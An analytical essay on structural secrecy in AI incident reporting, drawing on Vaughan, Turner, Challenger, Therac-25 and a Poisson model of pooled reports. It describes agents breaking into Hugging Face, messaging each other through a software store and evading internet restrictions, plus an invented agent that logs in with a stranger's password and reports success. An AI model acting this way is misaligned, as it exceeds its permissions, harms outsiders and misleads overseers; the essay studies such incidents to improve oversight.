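# Structural secrecy when AI incident evidence is split across developers, deployers and users

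## What structural secrecy is, and who sees what an AI agent does

Structural secrecy is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's name for the way an organization's own divisions keep people from knowing what is happening, even when nobody hides anything. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that AI agents had broken into its systems. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it did not know whose agents they were. They were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff got an alert on July 19 about agents misbehaving inside the company's own research systems, but did not connect them to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20.

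An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser or a code runner. It leaves traces with several parties. The company that trained the model has some, the business that uses it has others, and a stranger whose website the agent visited may have the only record of what it did there. If something goes wrong, each party may know too little to tell what happened, even if none is hiding anything. Pooling, which means bringing together reports or records from several organizations so they can be compared, seems an obvious remedy, but whether it works depends largely on why people missed the problem.

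### Vaughan's definition

*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) defines structural secrecy as the way "the structure of organizations and their regulatory relations impedes knowledge and understanding" of what people do at work. Vaughan developed the idea from her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, and she traces the secrecy to routine features that all organizations share.

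Some structural secrecy comes from how information travels. An executive summary conveys the main points by omitting the rest, and people who read only the summary never learn what was left out. Requiring that everything be sent to everyone can also leave people knowing less, because documents pile up and people stop reading them.

The division of work adds to this. People in one unit mostly cannot see what another unit does, especially from a distance, and specialist vocabulary can hide a problem even from colleagues in the same building. Vaughan also draws on earlier research into corporate wrongdoing in which each employee's act was legitimate by itself but the acts together broke the law, without some of the employees knowing.

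Overseers also depend on the people they oversee for information. NASA held a formal review before each launch and had safety panels inside and outside the agency. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and reviewers could only challenge the analysis that the engineers gave them.

Vaughan's definition of structural secrecy extends beyond a single organization to include regulators, and at NASA it also included contractors. The parties around an AI agent can be even less connected, since they may have no contract with each other or not know that the others exist. NASA held a meeting specifically to bring the information together, but a firm whose website an agent has misused has no such meeting with the company that trained the model. Structural secrecy is probably worse among these parties than inside NASA, though this is an inference from the mechanism, and Vaughan did not study it.

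Structural secrecy is easy to confuse with secrecy in the everyday sense, which is deliberate. *Secrecy at Work* adopts the philosopher Sissela Bok's definition, which counts only intentional concealment as secrecy. Vaughan argues that the public wrongly accused NASA's managers of this kind of concealment. As a rough test, a gap in knowledge is structural if it would remain even if no one involved had a motive to hide anything. This test is hard to apply to AI companies from outside, because someone who doesn't receive a record can't tell whether a lawyer held it back or no system ever forwarded it.

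Structural secrecy also differs from ignorance, because it requires that someone has the knowledge. If nobody logged what an agent did, rearranging the records will not recover that information.

Vaughan's best-known idea, the normalization of deviance, describes people who see a warning sign and gradually come to accept it. At NASA, engineers first treated each piece of damage to the shuttle's booster rockets as a raised risk, then analyzed it and reclassified it as acceptable. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, their repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan holds that structural secrecy helped this acceptance last, since people outside the engineering group could not see the trend and so could not overturn the group's judgment. The two problems still call for different remedies, because handing over the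 full records can end the secrecy but may not stop people from reading those records as normal.

### Turner's scattered information

The British sociologist Barry Turner had described something similar two decades earlier. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared public inquiries into three disasters and found that warning signs accumulate unnoticed over what he called an incubation period, until some event sets the disaster off. His evidence later grew to 84 British government inquiry reports from an eleven-year period, according to Choo (2008) in *Organizational disasters*.

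Turner's phrase for the condition was "variable disjunction of information". Howd (2018), in *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*, quotes his description of it: several parties handle a complex problem, they are "unable to obtain precisely the same information", and they end up with different interpretations of what the problem is. He also sorted the information that might have prevented a disaster by what had happened to it. Tombs (1990), in *Piper Alpha*, a study of the 1988 oil platform fire, sets the sorting out:

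- nobody knew it;
- people knew it but did not fully appreciate it;
- somebody knew it, but nobody put it together with the rest in time;
- it was there to be known, but had no place in the prevailing way of thinking.

Tombs considers the two middle cases fixable and the other two not, at least in the short term.

In practice it can be hard to tell which case one is looking at, as with the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown* treats them as a failure of assembly, because government agencies together held all the knowledge needed to anticipate them. Choo classes the same attacks as a blind spot, because American intelligence expected an attack overseas and read the incoming reports in that light. The two accounts could both be right, but they point to different remedies. A shared database would have helped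 a lot if the problem was assembly, but perhaps hardly at all if it was a blind spot.

Tombs takes a less charitable view of scattered information, arguing that on the oil platforms warnings often came from workers and trade unions, whom managers did not regard as a legitimate source, and that companies sometimes withheld information on purpose. Turner was aware of this too. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, quotes him on how powerful organizations get to specify which hazards they recognize. Calling secrecy "structural" should therefore not obscure the choices people made and could have made differently.

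Turner's evidence is also limited because it comes from government inquiries, which are held after things go wrong. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents quoted in the retrospective, complained that investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not fail. Turner's cases therefore support the claim that scattered warnings commonly come before disasters, but they cannot show how often such warnings appear without a disaster following.

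### Who sees what of one agent run

Up to seven kinds of party are involved with an AI agent. The developer trains the model. A cloud provider may run the model on its own computers for others. The deployer uses the model in its own product or operations, and the user gives the agent a task. An affected outsider is a person or organization that did not choose to use the agent but is affected by its actions. Outside evaluators test models independently, and regulators enforce whatever rules apply.

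In an invented example, a software company sells a bookkeeping agent built on another company's model, which it rents through a cloud provider. A bookkeeper at a furniture shop asks the agent to match last month's invoices against the suppliers' records. One supplier, a timber wholesaler, keeps its records behind a login, and the shop's login has expired. The agent searches the shop's old emails, finds a password belonging to one of the wholesaler's employees, logs in as that employee, downloads the missing invoices and reports that everything matches.

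The table assumes an ordinary arrangement in which each company keeps records of its own part and shares them only when asked. In the table, a transcript is the record of one agent run, including its instructions, actions and outputs. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Usually only the developer can see it in full.

| Party | What it can see | What it lacks |
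|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's behavior in training and in its own tests; overall usage figures | This run, unless the cloud provider or the software company passes it on |
| Cloud provider | Which customer called the model, when and how much; the text itself, if it keeps it | What happened on the wholesaler's site; whether anyone had permitted the login |
| Deployer (the software company) | The transcript, including the login and the download | The full chain of thought; whose password it was; similar runs at other deployers |
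| User (the bookkeeper) | The request and the answer that everything matches | How the agent got the last invoices |
| Affected outsider (the wholesaler) | A login with a valid password from an unfamiliar address; the files downloaded | That an AI agent did it, whose agent it was, and why |
| Outside evaluator | The model's behavior in the evaluator's own tests | Runs in real use, unless a company shares them |
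| Regulator | Whatever somebody reports | Everything else |

This run is an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system's behavior caused harm or broke a limit that people had set for it. If the wholesaler's site had rejected the old password, the run would have been a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not. None of the parties in the table is well placed to identify it as an incident or a near miss. The bookkeeper sees a finished task. The software company has a transcript that ends in success, like thousands of others. The wholesaler, if it notices at all, will probably suspect a person with a stolen password.

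What each party can see depends on the arrangement. If the software company had bought access directly from the developer, the developer would be running the model itself and could hold both the text of the run and the chain of thought. Contracts and retention settings also affect how much each party can see. Evaluators can gain access after an incident, as when OpenAI brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess its agents' behavior in the July incident, but someone first had to know that the incident had happened.

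### Three ways to miss what is happening

In the bookkeeping example, "sharing incident data" involves at least three jobs, though people tend to talk about it as one. A measure that helps with one job can be useless for the others.

In the scattered pattern, many holders each have one of a set of similar events. If the model produces such an event once in a million runs, and 500 companies each run it 20,000 times a year, there will be about ten events a year in ten million runs. In roughly nine years out of ten, no company will see two of them. Each company that notices its one event has good reason to call it a fluke, and only someone who can count across companies can see the pattern. Pooling the events is the natural remedy, but the person counting also needs the denominator, which is the total number of runs, because ten events in ten million runs mean something very different from ten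 in ten thousand.

A split event is a single event for which two parties each hold part of the record. Here, the wholesaler has the login and the software company has the transcript. They lack record linkage, which means establishing that records held by different parties describe the same event or the same actor. A time, a network address and an account name might be enough to do this if one person could compare both records. Collecting more cases like this from other companies would not help. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from its intruder, enough to reconstruct the timeline, and still did not know which model was involved. Linkage is harder when the actor is a swarm, meaning many agents of one developer that communicate and act together without anyone having told them to. The record of one break-in is then spread across the transcripts of many runs.

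Evidence is misread when it reaches someone who could act on it and that person draws the wrong conclusion. In January 1995 the Singapore futures exchange sent two formal letters to the local arm of Barings Bank about a possible rule violation and about its ability to cover its trades. Choo reports that no investigation followed, and unauthorized trading losses bankrupted the bank the next month. A milder case occurred at OpenAI on June 27, 2026, when responders traced a security alert to agents that were using a software store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Neither pooling nor linkage corrects a misreading, and pooling could make one more likely if it gives the people who judge the reports too many to handle. Such overload was part of what Vaughan found at NASA.

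### Why a missed pattern matters

Missing the pattern matters mainly because small failures may come before a serious loss of control, in which an agent acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot promptly stop it. If the small events stayed small, the harm would be minor, such as an agent downloading invoices it should not have or someone having to change some passwords.

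The worry is worth taking seriously partly because a model that uses a stranger's password to finish a bookkeeping task has shown a disposition that could do far more damage in a more capable agent with wider access. Less harm is done if the disposition is discovered in the small case. Small failures can also combine. Perrow found that most accidents in risky systems stem from one major, preventable failure, but a substantial minority come from two or more small failures interacting in a way nobody expected.

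Local repairs make the pattern harder to see. Vaughan describes engineers who traced each piece of booster damage to some local peculiarity, fixed it, saw no damage on the next missions and then found a new problem. The software company could do the same with its agent. Blocking access to old emails might stop the trouble there, but the model would be just as likely as before to use any password it finds at the other companies that use it.

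The July 2026 incident offers some evidence about AI agents themselves. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages and getting around internet restrictions since May, and the company concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But this is a single sequence that people reconstructed backwards from a bad outcome, which is what Perrow complained about. Agents presumably do many odd things that don't lead to bad outcomes. Telling those apart from the ones that do requires records of near misses and uneventful runs as well as disasters, and nobody has much reason to report the uneventful runs.

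## Case studies of earlier disasters: Challenger and Therac-25

Two disasters of the 1980s left unusually full records of who knew what and when. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. In both cases some people had seen signs of the fault well beforehand. At NASA those people worked on one program and met regularly, but the hospitals that used the Therac-25 mostly didn't know about each other's accidents.

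### What people knew about Challenger's seals

Challenger was lost because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, one as a backup. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident in 1986 traced the trouble to a pressure test in 1977, in which the joint opened slightly instead of closing as the designers had predicted. Thiokol's engineers didn't expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, considered the design unacceptable and drafted two memos objecting to it, which his branch chief signed. Thiokol apparently never received copies. Ray also visited an O-ring manufacturer, whose staff worried that the design placed too much demand on the ring. There is no record that anyone told Thiokol about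 this either.

In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded one of the primary O-rings to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion found in a joint between booster segments before the Challenger accident. Nobody at Marshall entered it in the center's problem-tracking system, and no flight review discussed it until March 1984, after the tenth flight returned with more O-ring damage.

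Marshall had accepted that the second O-ring might not seal once the joint opened, and in December 1982 it reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. Staff at Thiokol and Marshall kept using the old classification, which assumed a backup, in their documents. A senior shuttle manager who had handled the change testified that he thought it applied only to rare, extreme combinations of dimensions.

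### How doubt dropped out on the way up

NASA's pre-launch reviews began with the booster engineers and ended at headquarters. The Presidential Commission documented what people presented at each level, and the charts contained less and less detail as the reviews moved up.

The flight of January 1985 was the coldest so far, with the O-rings at 53°F. Soot got past the primary ring in two of the joints between segments, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. On February 8, Thiokol showed Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, 26 charts on the damage and concluded that low temperature had made such leaks more likely. Four days later, the next board received a slightly shorter version with the same conclusion. On February 21, Mulloy showed headquarters two charts, neither of which mentioned temperature. Headquarters was told that the risk was acceptable, partly because of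 "redundancy", which the official classification had ruled out two years earlier.

The wording of reports also softened as they moved up the hierarchy. After the November 1985 flight, engineers reported at a December 2 review that they had found erosion in both nozzle joints, where the nozzle meets the booster case. Two days later, Mulloy described the seals' performance as "within experience base". On December 11, headquarters heard that the flight had produced no anomalies. Mulloy's description was accurate in a sense, but the experience base had grown with each damaged seal, so staying within it offered little reassurance.

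In June 1985, engineers opened a nozzle joint from an earlier flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed and that gas had begun to erode the secondary ring. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission found that two of the senior managers above him knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. On January 23, 1986, after Thiokol had proposed closing the problem, the staff who ran Marshall's tracking system marked it as closed. Mulloy said this was an error. Asked why he had wanted to close a problem he was still trying to fix, Thiokol's Brian Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's quality staff relied on the tracking system to check that open problems came up in the reviews, so this one did not come up as an open constraint.

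NASA headquarters did have some knowledge of the seal problem. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed officials there on every earlier case of seal damage and called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical". They also advised that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued.

The final chance to stop the launch was a telephone conference on the evening of January 27, with 34 people at three sites. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching in the cold. During a private break in the call, their managers reversed the recommendation. Vaughan notes that people at the other two sites didn't know the engineers still objected, because the line was muted. The engineers didn't know that people at those sites had been expecting a cancellation.

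### Vaughan's finding that people followed the rules

Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that she went into the archives expecting to find misconduct. She used more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, the Commission's hearings and her own interviews to reconstruct the decisions about the boosters in the order people made them, starting in 1977. Following that order made her somewhat less likely to interpret the decisions in light of the explosion.

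Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an aviation consultancy's summary of Diane Vaughan's work, describes how she tested the misconduct theory. She compared the three most controversial alleged rule violations with NASA's own procedures and found that the managers had followed them each time. Members of the Commission had thought "waiver" meant recklessly setting requirements aside, but it was the name of a formal process.

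If Vaughan is right, stricter enforcement of the existing rules wouldn't have brought the doubts to headquarters. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the Presidential Commission's much harsher view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known of the hazard and failed to inform senior officials. The two accounts seem to conflict directly on at least one point, whether rules were broken. Vaughan holds that none were, but the Commission held that NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level up, which it hadn't done.

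Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, rejects Vaughan's conclusion altogether. He argues that flying with a known flaw was an irresponsible choice, whatever the rules allowed, and that calling it a mistake excuses the people who made it. He also uses her own evidence against her, citing her report that top officials purposely weakened NASA's internal safety system and cut the budget for safety staff. This is a strong argument about blame, but it weakens her account of how information moved less, since a smaller safety staff learns less whatever the reason for the cuts. It does mean that some of the secrecy she calls structural was a foreseeable result of decisions by people at the top.

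### Six overdoses at four hospitals

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, which it made from a far stronger electron beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the turntable was in the wrong place, a patient could receive a dangerously concentrated beam. AECL's previous model had separate hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, correspondence and government files.

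The first known overdose took place in Marietta, Georgia, on June 3, 1985. The patient told the technician he had burned her, and he replied that this wasn't possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal treatment is about 200. Still called AECL to ask whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it couldn't. The patient sued in November. AECL nevertheless told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1986 that nobody had reported the incident to it before that March, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions".

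Seven weeks after the Marietta overdose, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped during a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did, but the machine kept pausing and locked after the fifth pause. An AECL technician later put the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. The FDA and the Canadian regulator learned of a problem. AECL wrote to four American users, asking them to check the position of the equipment by eye, but didn't mention that a patient had been hurt. After modifying the switch system, it told hospitals that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. The Canadian regulator asked for an independent check on the turntable that November, but AECL didn't install one.

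In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped red burn on her hip. The hospital staff looked for a cause and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. In January they wrote to AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25. AECL replied with two pages of reasons why the machine could not have caused the burn, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The staff recorded the cause as unknown, and the hospital's physicist later explained that they had believed the claim about the modified machine's safety.

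In Tyler, Texas, on March 21, 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed her mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit him a second time. He died five months later. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day, and one reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, says he asked AECL whether there had been other overexposures, and that its staff said they knew of none. AECL's staff suggested an electrical fault, but an outside engineering firm found nothing wrong, and the machine went back into use on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction and got the same message, and a second patient died within three weeks.

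Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much effort, they reproduced Malfunction 54. It occurred when the operator corrected the treatment mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds. The turntable then moved to the position for electrons while the beam kept its settings for X-rays. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce this until Hager explained how fast the typing had to be. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

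The FDA first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. AECL's report followed on April 15, and on May 2 the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective. The FDA apparently learned about the Marietta accident only after the Tyler accidents, roughly a year late. At the time, the law required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report such events.

The last known overdose occurred in January 1987, again in Yakima, and came from a different bug. The software skipped its check of the turntable on every 256th pass through one part of the program, and the operator happened to give a command at that moment. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He too developed a striped burn, and in February the hospital concluded that its patient from a year earlier had also been overdosed. An FDA official thought the same bug had probably caused the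 Hamilton accident, in which case AECL's changes to the switch system had not addressed the cause.

### What changed when users compared notes

After the Tyler accidents, Therac-25 users formed a group. At its first meeting, in 1986, everyone present complained about getting too little information, and AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumors. The members also learned about each other's repairs, such as a safety circuit that a clinic in Vancouver had already added.

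In March 1987, 21 months after the overdose in Marietta, the users met again, this time with AECL and with American and Canadian regulators. In one day, they reviewed all six accidents and agreed on a list of changes. Leveson and Turner credit the users with finding the problems and forcing AECL to respond.

Word also reached users of the older Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 used for teaching had been blowing fuses since it arrived, sometimes three times a week when new students started and then not for months. Frank Borger, the physicist there, heard about the accidents in Tyler, Texas, and spent two months looking for a connection. He found that students edited the settings in unusual ways and set off the same bug, but the older machine's protective circuits kept it from hurting anyone. The blown fuses were years of near misses that had looked like an electrical nuisance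 until someone in Texas explained what to look for.

### Which case is closer to AI agents

The Therac-25 is the better comparison for a model that many companies use. Each hospital, like a deployer, saw what happened to its own patients but couldn't inspect the software, and it heard about other hospitals mainly through the manufacturer, AECL. AECL, like a developer, had the code but saw little of what happened in use. Challenger is more useful for understanding a single developer, where a team's worry may pass through several summaries before it reaches someone who can stop a release.

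The Therac-25 also complicates the case for pooling evidence. By the time Hager asked about other accidents, AECL had investigated Hamilton, received Yakima's letter and taken Still's call from Marietta. By AECL's own account, it also received the Marietta lawsuit that month. One company therefore already held all this evidence, but its engineers believed that an overdose was impossible, and it had customers and a lawsuit to worry about. Leveson and Turner call its answer to Hager odd. They also cite signs that AECL had no procedure for following up reports of suspected accidents. Disorganization and concealment may both have played a part, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

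Even so, the Tyler accidents are one of the most concrete arguments for pooling incident reports. Hager had three weeks between the two accidents, a working machine and a strong wish to know what had gone wrong, and he spent that time on an electrical theory. If someone had told him about Hamilton and Yakima, he might well have kept the machine switched off. That would have protected the second patient, but it wouldn't have identified the bug. Hager needed the exact sequence of keystrokes to do that, and only the operator remembered it. When users later asked AECL for a printed log to help diagnose faults, AECL said the computer didn't have enough memory.

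AI incidents differ from the Therac-25 accidents in two ways. Eleven hospitals whose physicists attend the same conference can find each other far more easily than thousands of companies that rent the same model. A radiation burn is also hard to miss, at least eventually, while an agent that has misused a password may leave behind only a task that looks finished.

### Whether the signals were clear at the time

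A skeptic can say that all of this is hindsight. Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic version of this argument in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), on the Japanese attack of December 1941. American officials had plenty of evidence that pointed to the attack, but these "signals" were mixed with a much larger amount of "noise", her term for evidence that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. After the attack, anyone could pick out the signals. On this view, pooling more reports may not help, because it adds noise along with the signals.

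Warning signs about the Therac-25 were certainly hard to distinguish from routine faults and uneventful treatments. At one clinic, the machine reported 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler center had treated more than 500 patients with it before the first accident there. Investigating every error message would have left operators time to treat very few patients.

The Challenger evidence was also less clear than people usually suggest. The night before the launch, managers looked at temperature only for flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights. The joints between booster segments had damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Vaughan calls the correlation conclusive, but the Commission's flight-by-flight list also covers the nozzle joints, where damage was more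 common. Counting both kinds of joint, all four cold flights had damage, as did ten of the nineteen warm flights whose boosters could be inspected (the twentieth flight's boosters sank). If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the damaged ones by chance about once in 250 times on the first count, but about once in nine on the second. Someone who didn't yet know which joint would fail had no obvious reason to prefer the first count.

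Tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985 added to the evidence from the flight record. An O-ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol sent these results to Marshall in August but didn't mention temperature when it gave a presentation on the seals at Marshall in September.

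This supports Vaughan's point that much of the information was available and people didn't read it as danger. She argues that the engineers saw each piece of damage as a weak, mixed or routine signal. They knew, for example, that the high-pressure air they used to check the seals was blowing holes in the protective putty, and that hot gas came through those holes. As they raised the pressure, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints went from 12 percent to 88 percent. They kept the higher pressure because it tested the seal more reliably. Nobody was missing a document here, so it's hard to see what pooling the evidence could have added.

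One way to guard against hindsight is to ask whether anyone drew the right conclusion before the outcome, and some people did. Within weeks of the first Therac-25 overdose, Still asked AECL about an unspread electron beam. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that the failure of a joint between booster segments could kill the crew. These warnings weaken the hindsight objection, especially for the Therac-25, where Hager asked directly about other cases and got a wrong answer. The objection keeps some force because investigators looked for memos about the part that failed. The shuttle had millions of other parts, and engineers may have written equally alarming memos about some that never caused problems. A NASA official who approved the waiver for the joint recalled that people in the program had considered the boosters among the least of their worries.

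Both studies also have gaps that come from their sources. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation of the Therac-25. Much of what we know about AECL comes from lawsuits and letters, in which people had positions to defend.

Studies like these can show that competent people went for years without connecting the evidence, and often exactly where a piece of it stopped being passed on. Like Turner's inquiries, they leave out the cases that ended well, so they can't show how many manufacturers have told a worried customer that a fault was impossible and been right. The managers who looked only at flights with damaged seals similarly left out the flights with undamaged ones.

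## A statistical model of what pooling gains and when it fails

The physicist in Tyler would have done better if he had seen other hospitals' reports, but one case can't show how much pooling helps or how complete the reports have to be. A small probability model gives a rough estimate of both for similar events scattered across many companies.

The usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If a town averages three house fires a year, about one year in twenty will have none and about one in twenty will have six, just by chance. With an average of λ events, the chance of exactly k events is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

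### Twenty companies, counting alone and together

Suppose twenty companies use the same model, and each runs 50,000 agent sessions (single runs on one task) a month. Once in 100,000 sessions the agent does something worrying, such as logging in with a stranger's password, which comes to 0.5 events per company per month. Harmless look-alikes, such as using a login with its owner's permission, add another 0.1. Nobody can tell the two apart without investigating, and each company investigates, or escalates, once it has three similar reports in a month.

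Each company therefore receives an average of 0.6 reports a month. The formula gives a 54.9% chance of no reports, 32.9% of one and 9.9% of two, which leaves 2.3% for three or more. The chance that all twenty companies stay below three is 0.977 to the twentieth power, or about 63%, so the chance that at least one company escalates is about 37%. If the worrying behavior didn't exist and there were only look-alikes, the same calculation would give a false-alarm chance of about 0.3%.

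Now suppose the companies pool their reports, so that the combined total averages twelve a month, ten real and two look-alikes. The pool can't keep the threshold of three, because look-alikes alone would reach it in about a third of months. The lowest threshold that keeps false alarms as rare as before is eight. Even with this higher threshold, the chance of detection rises to about 91%.

Pooling mostly makes escalation happen sooner. Without it, the chance of escalation is 37% a month, so the first escalation comes after an average of 2.7 months and about 27 real events. With pooling, it comes after 1.1 months and about 11 events.

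### When most events never reach the pool

These results assume that every event is reported to the pool. If only a tenth are, the pool would receive an average of 1.2 reports a month and would almost never reach the threshold of eight. The threshold could be lowered to three without causing more false alarms than there were before pooling, but the chance of detection would still be only about 12%, well below the companies' chance when working separately. The table shows results for some reporting rates in between, using the lowest threshold for each pool that meets the same limit on false alarms.

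| Arrangement | Threshold | Chance of detection in a month | Chance of a false alarm in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company alone | 3 | 37% | 0.3% |
| Pool, every event reported | 8 | 91% | 0.1% |
| Pool, half reported | 6 | 55% | 0.06% |
| Pool, a third reported | 5 | 37% | 0.06% |
| Pool, a tenth reported | 3 | 12% | 0.1% |

Complete reporting therefore matters as much as having a pool. Companies that keep counting their own incidents lose nothing from an incomplete pool. The pool does harm if they stop counting, or if someone takes its lack of a warning signal as evidence that nothing is wrong.

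The reason the events are missing also matters. The 12% is worse than the 37% only if companies notice their events and don't report them. If they notice just a tenth of them, their own chance of detection falls to less than 0.1%, and the same thin pool is a large improvement. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a reporting system for AI, lists both problems. Voluntary systems tend to miss events even when they protect reporters from liability, and no system can collect an event that the people involved didn't recognize. The bookkeeper whose agent borrowed a password, for example, wouldn't have known there was anything to report.

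### Duplicates, labels and uneven rates

The model's other assumptions are also optimistic. One is that each event produces one report. If a deployer and a user both report everything they see, each event is counted twice. Four look-alikes are then enough to reach eight reports, and the false-alarm chance rises from 0.1% to 14%, or about one month in seven.

Drug regulators have this problem. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,297 reports to the FDA by hand and found that 901 were duplicates. One event had 21 reports, more than twice the number needed to set off the invented pool's alarm. The sample came from twelve reviews of suspected drug problems, so the share of duplicates is probably much lower elsewhere. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, a review of earlier research, cites an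 estimate of 2.5% for the World Health Organization's database.

Removing duplicates is hard. In only 29% of the FDA's duplicate sets did all the reports use the same terms for what had happened to the patient. Comparing the written descriptions helps. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for AI incidents by ranking known incidents by how closely their text resembles a new report. But Janiczak and colleagues found that similarity works much less well among reports about the same drug problem. A cutoff that caught 92% of the duplicates among those reports also caught 30% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. This is a problem for a pool meant to find separate events that look alike, because merging them would erase the pattern.

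Inconsistent labels cause the opposite error. If the twenty companies split the password logins equally among four headings, each heading averages three reports a month instead of twelve, and the chance that any heading reaches eight is about 5%. Lowering the threshold to five raises detection to 56%, still far short of 91%. Disagreement like this is normal, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026). They note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that reasonable people classify the same incident differently and that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

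*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes counting two incidents as the same kind of failure if the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both. "Be more careful" doesn't qualify as a mechanism. This test is better than arguing about names, but the result depends on which fix people think of. For example, one agent might find a password in old emails and another might find one in a shared spreadsheet. Blocking access to email would stop only the first, which makes them two kinds of failure, but checking that the login belongs to the user would stop both, which makes them one.

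The model also assumes that the behavior is spread evenly across companies. If all ten real events happen at one company, perhaps because of how it has set up its agent, that company will reach three reports in 99.7% of months without pooling. The pool's figure stays at 91%, but drops to almost zero if that company doesn't report to it. The company could still learn from pooling that nobody else has the problem, which would point to its own setup as the cause.

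A model update breaks the Poisson assumptions. *Statistical Intervals for a Poisson Distribution*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of lightning that shuts down several computer systems at once, so that the failures are no longer independent and the rate is no longer steady. If an update makes the behavior ten times as common at all twenty companies, each has an 88% chance of escalating on its own, so a pool is hardly needed to notice that something is wrong. The pool would still help by showing that every company's count jumped in the same week, which one company can't see alone and which points to the model.

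But an update can also multiply the look-alikes, for example by changing the wording of the agent's output so that it triggers a filter. If look-alikes triple at every company, the chance of a false alarm rises from 0.3% to 7% for the separate companies and from 0.1% to 26% for the pool. Adding up twenty companies' reports averages out chance variation at individual companies, but not an error they all share.

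### Comparing models without knowing how much people use them

The invented example assumed a million sessions a month, but a real pool may contain only reports, with no count of sessions. Gailmard and colleagues point out that without usage figures, reports are little help in judging the size of a risk. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA's aviation reports, which carry a similar warning, can't be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

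Drug safety has a partial substitute for usage data, the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of one product's reports that concern a given problem with the same share for all other products. Suppose a pool holds 200 reports about model A, 12 of them about password misuse, and 3,000 reports about other models, 30 of them about password misuse. The shares are 6% and 1%, so the ratio is 6. The calculation doesn't require the number of people who use model A, because the model's other reports serve as a rough proxy for its use.

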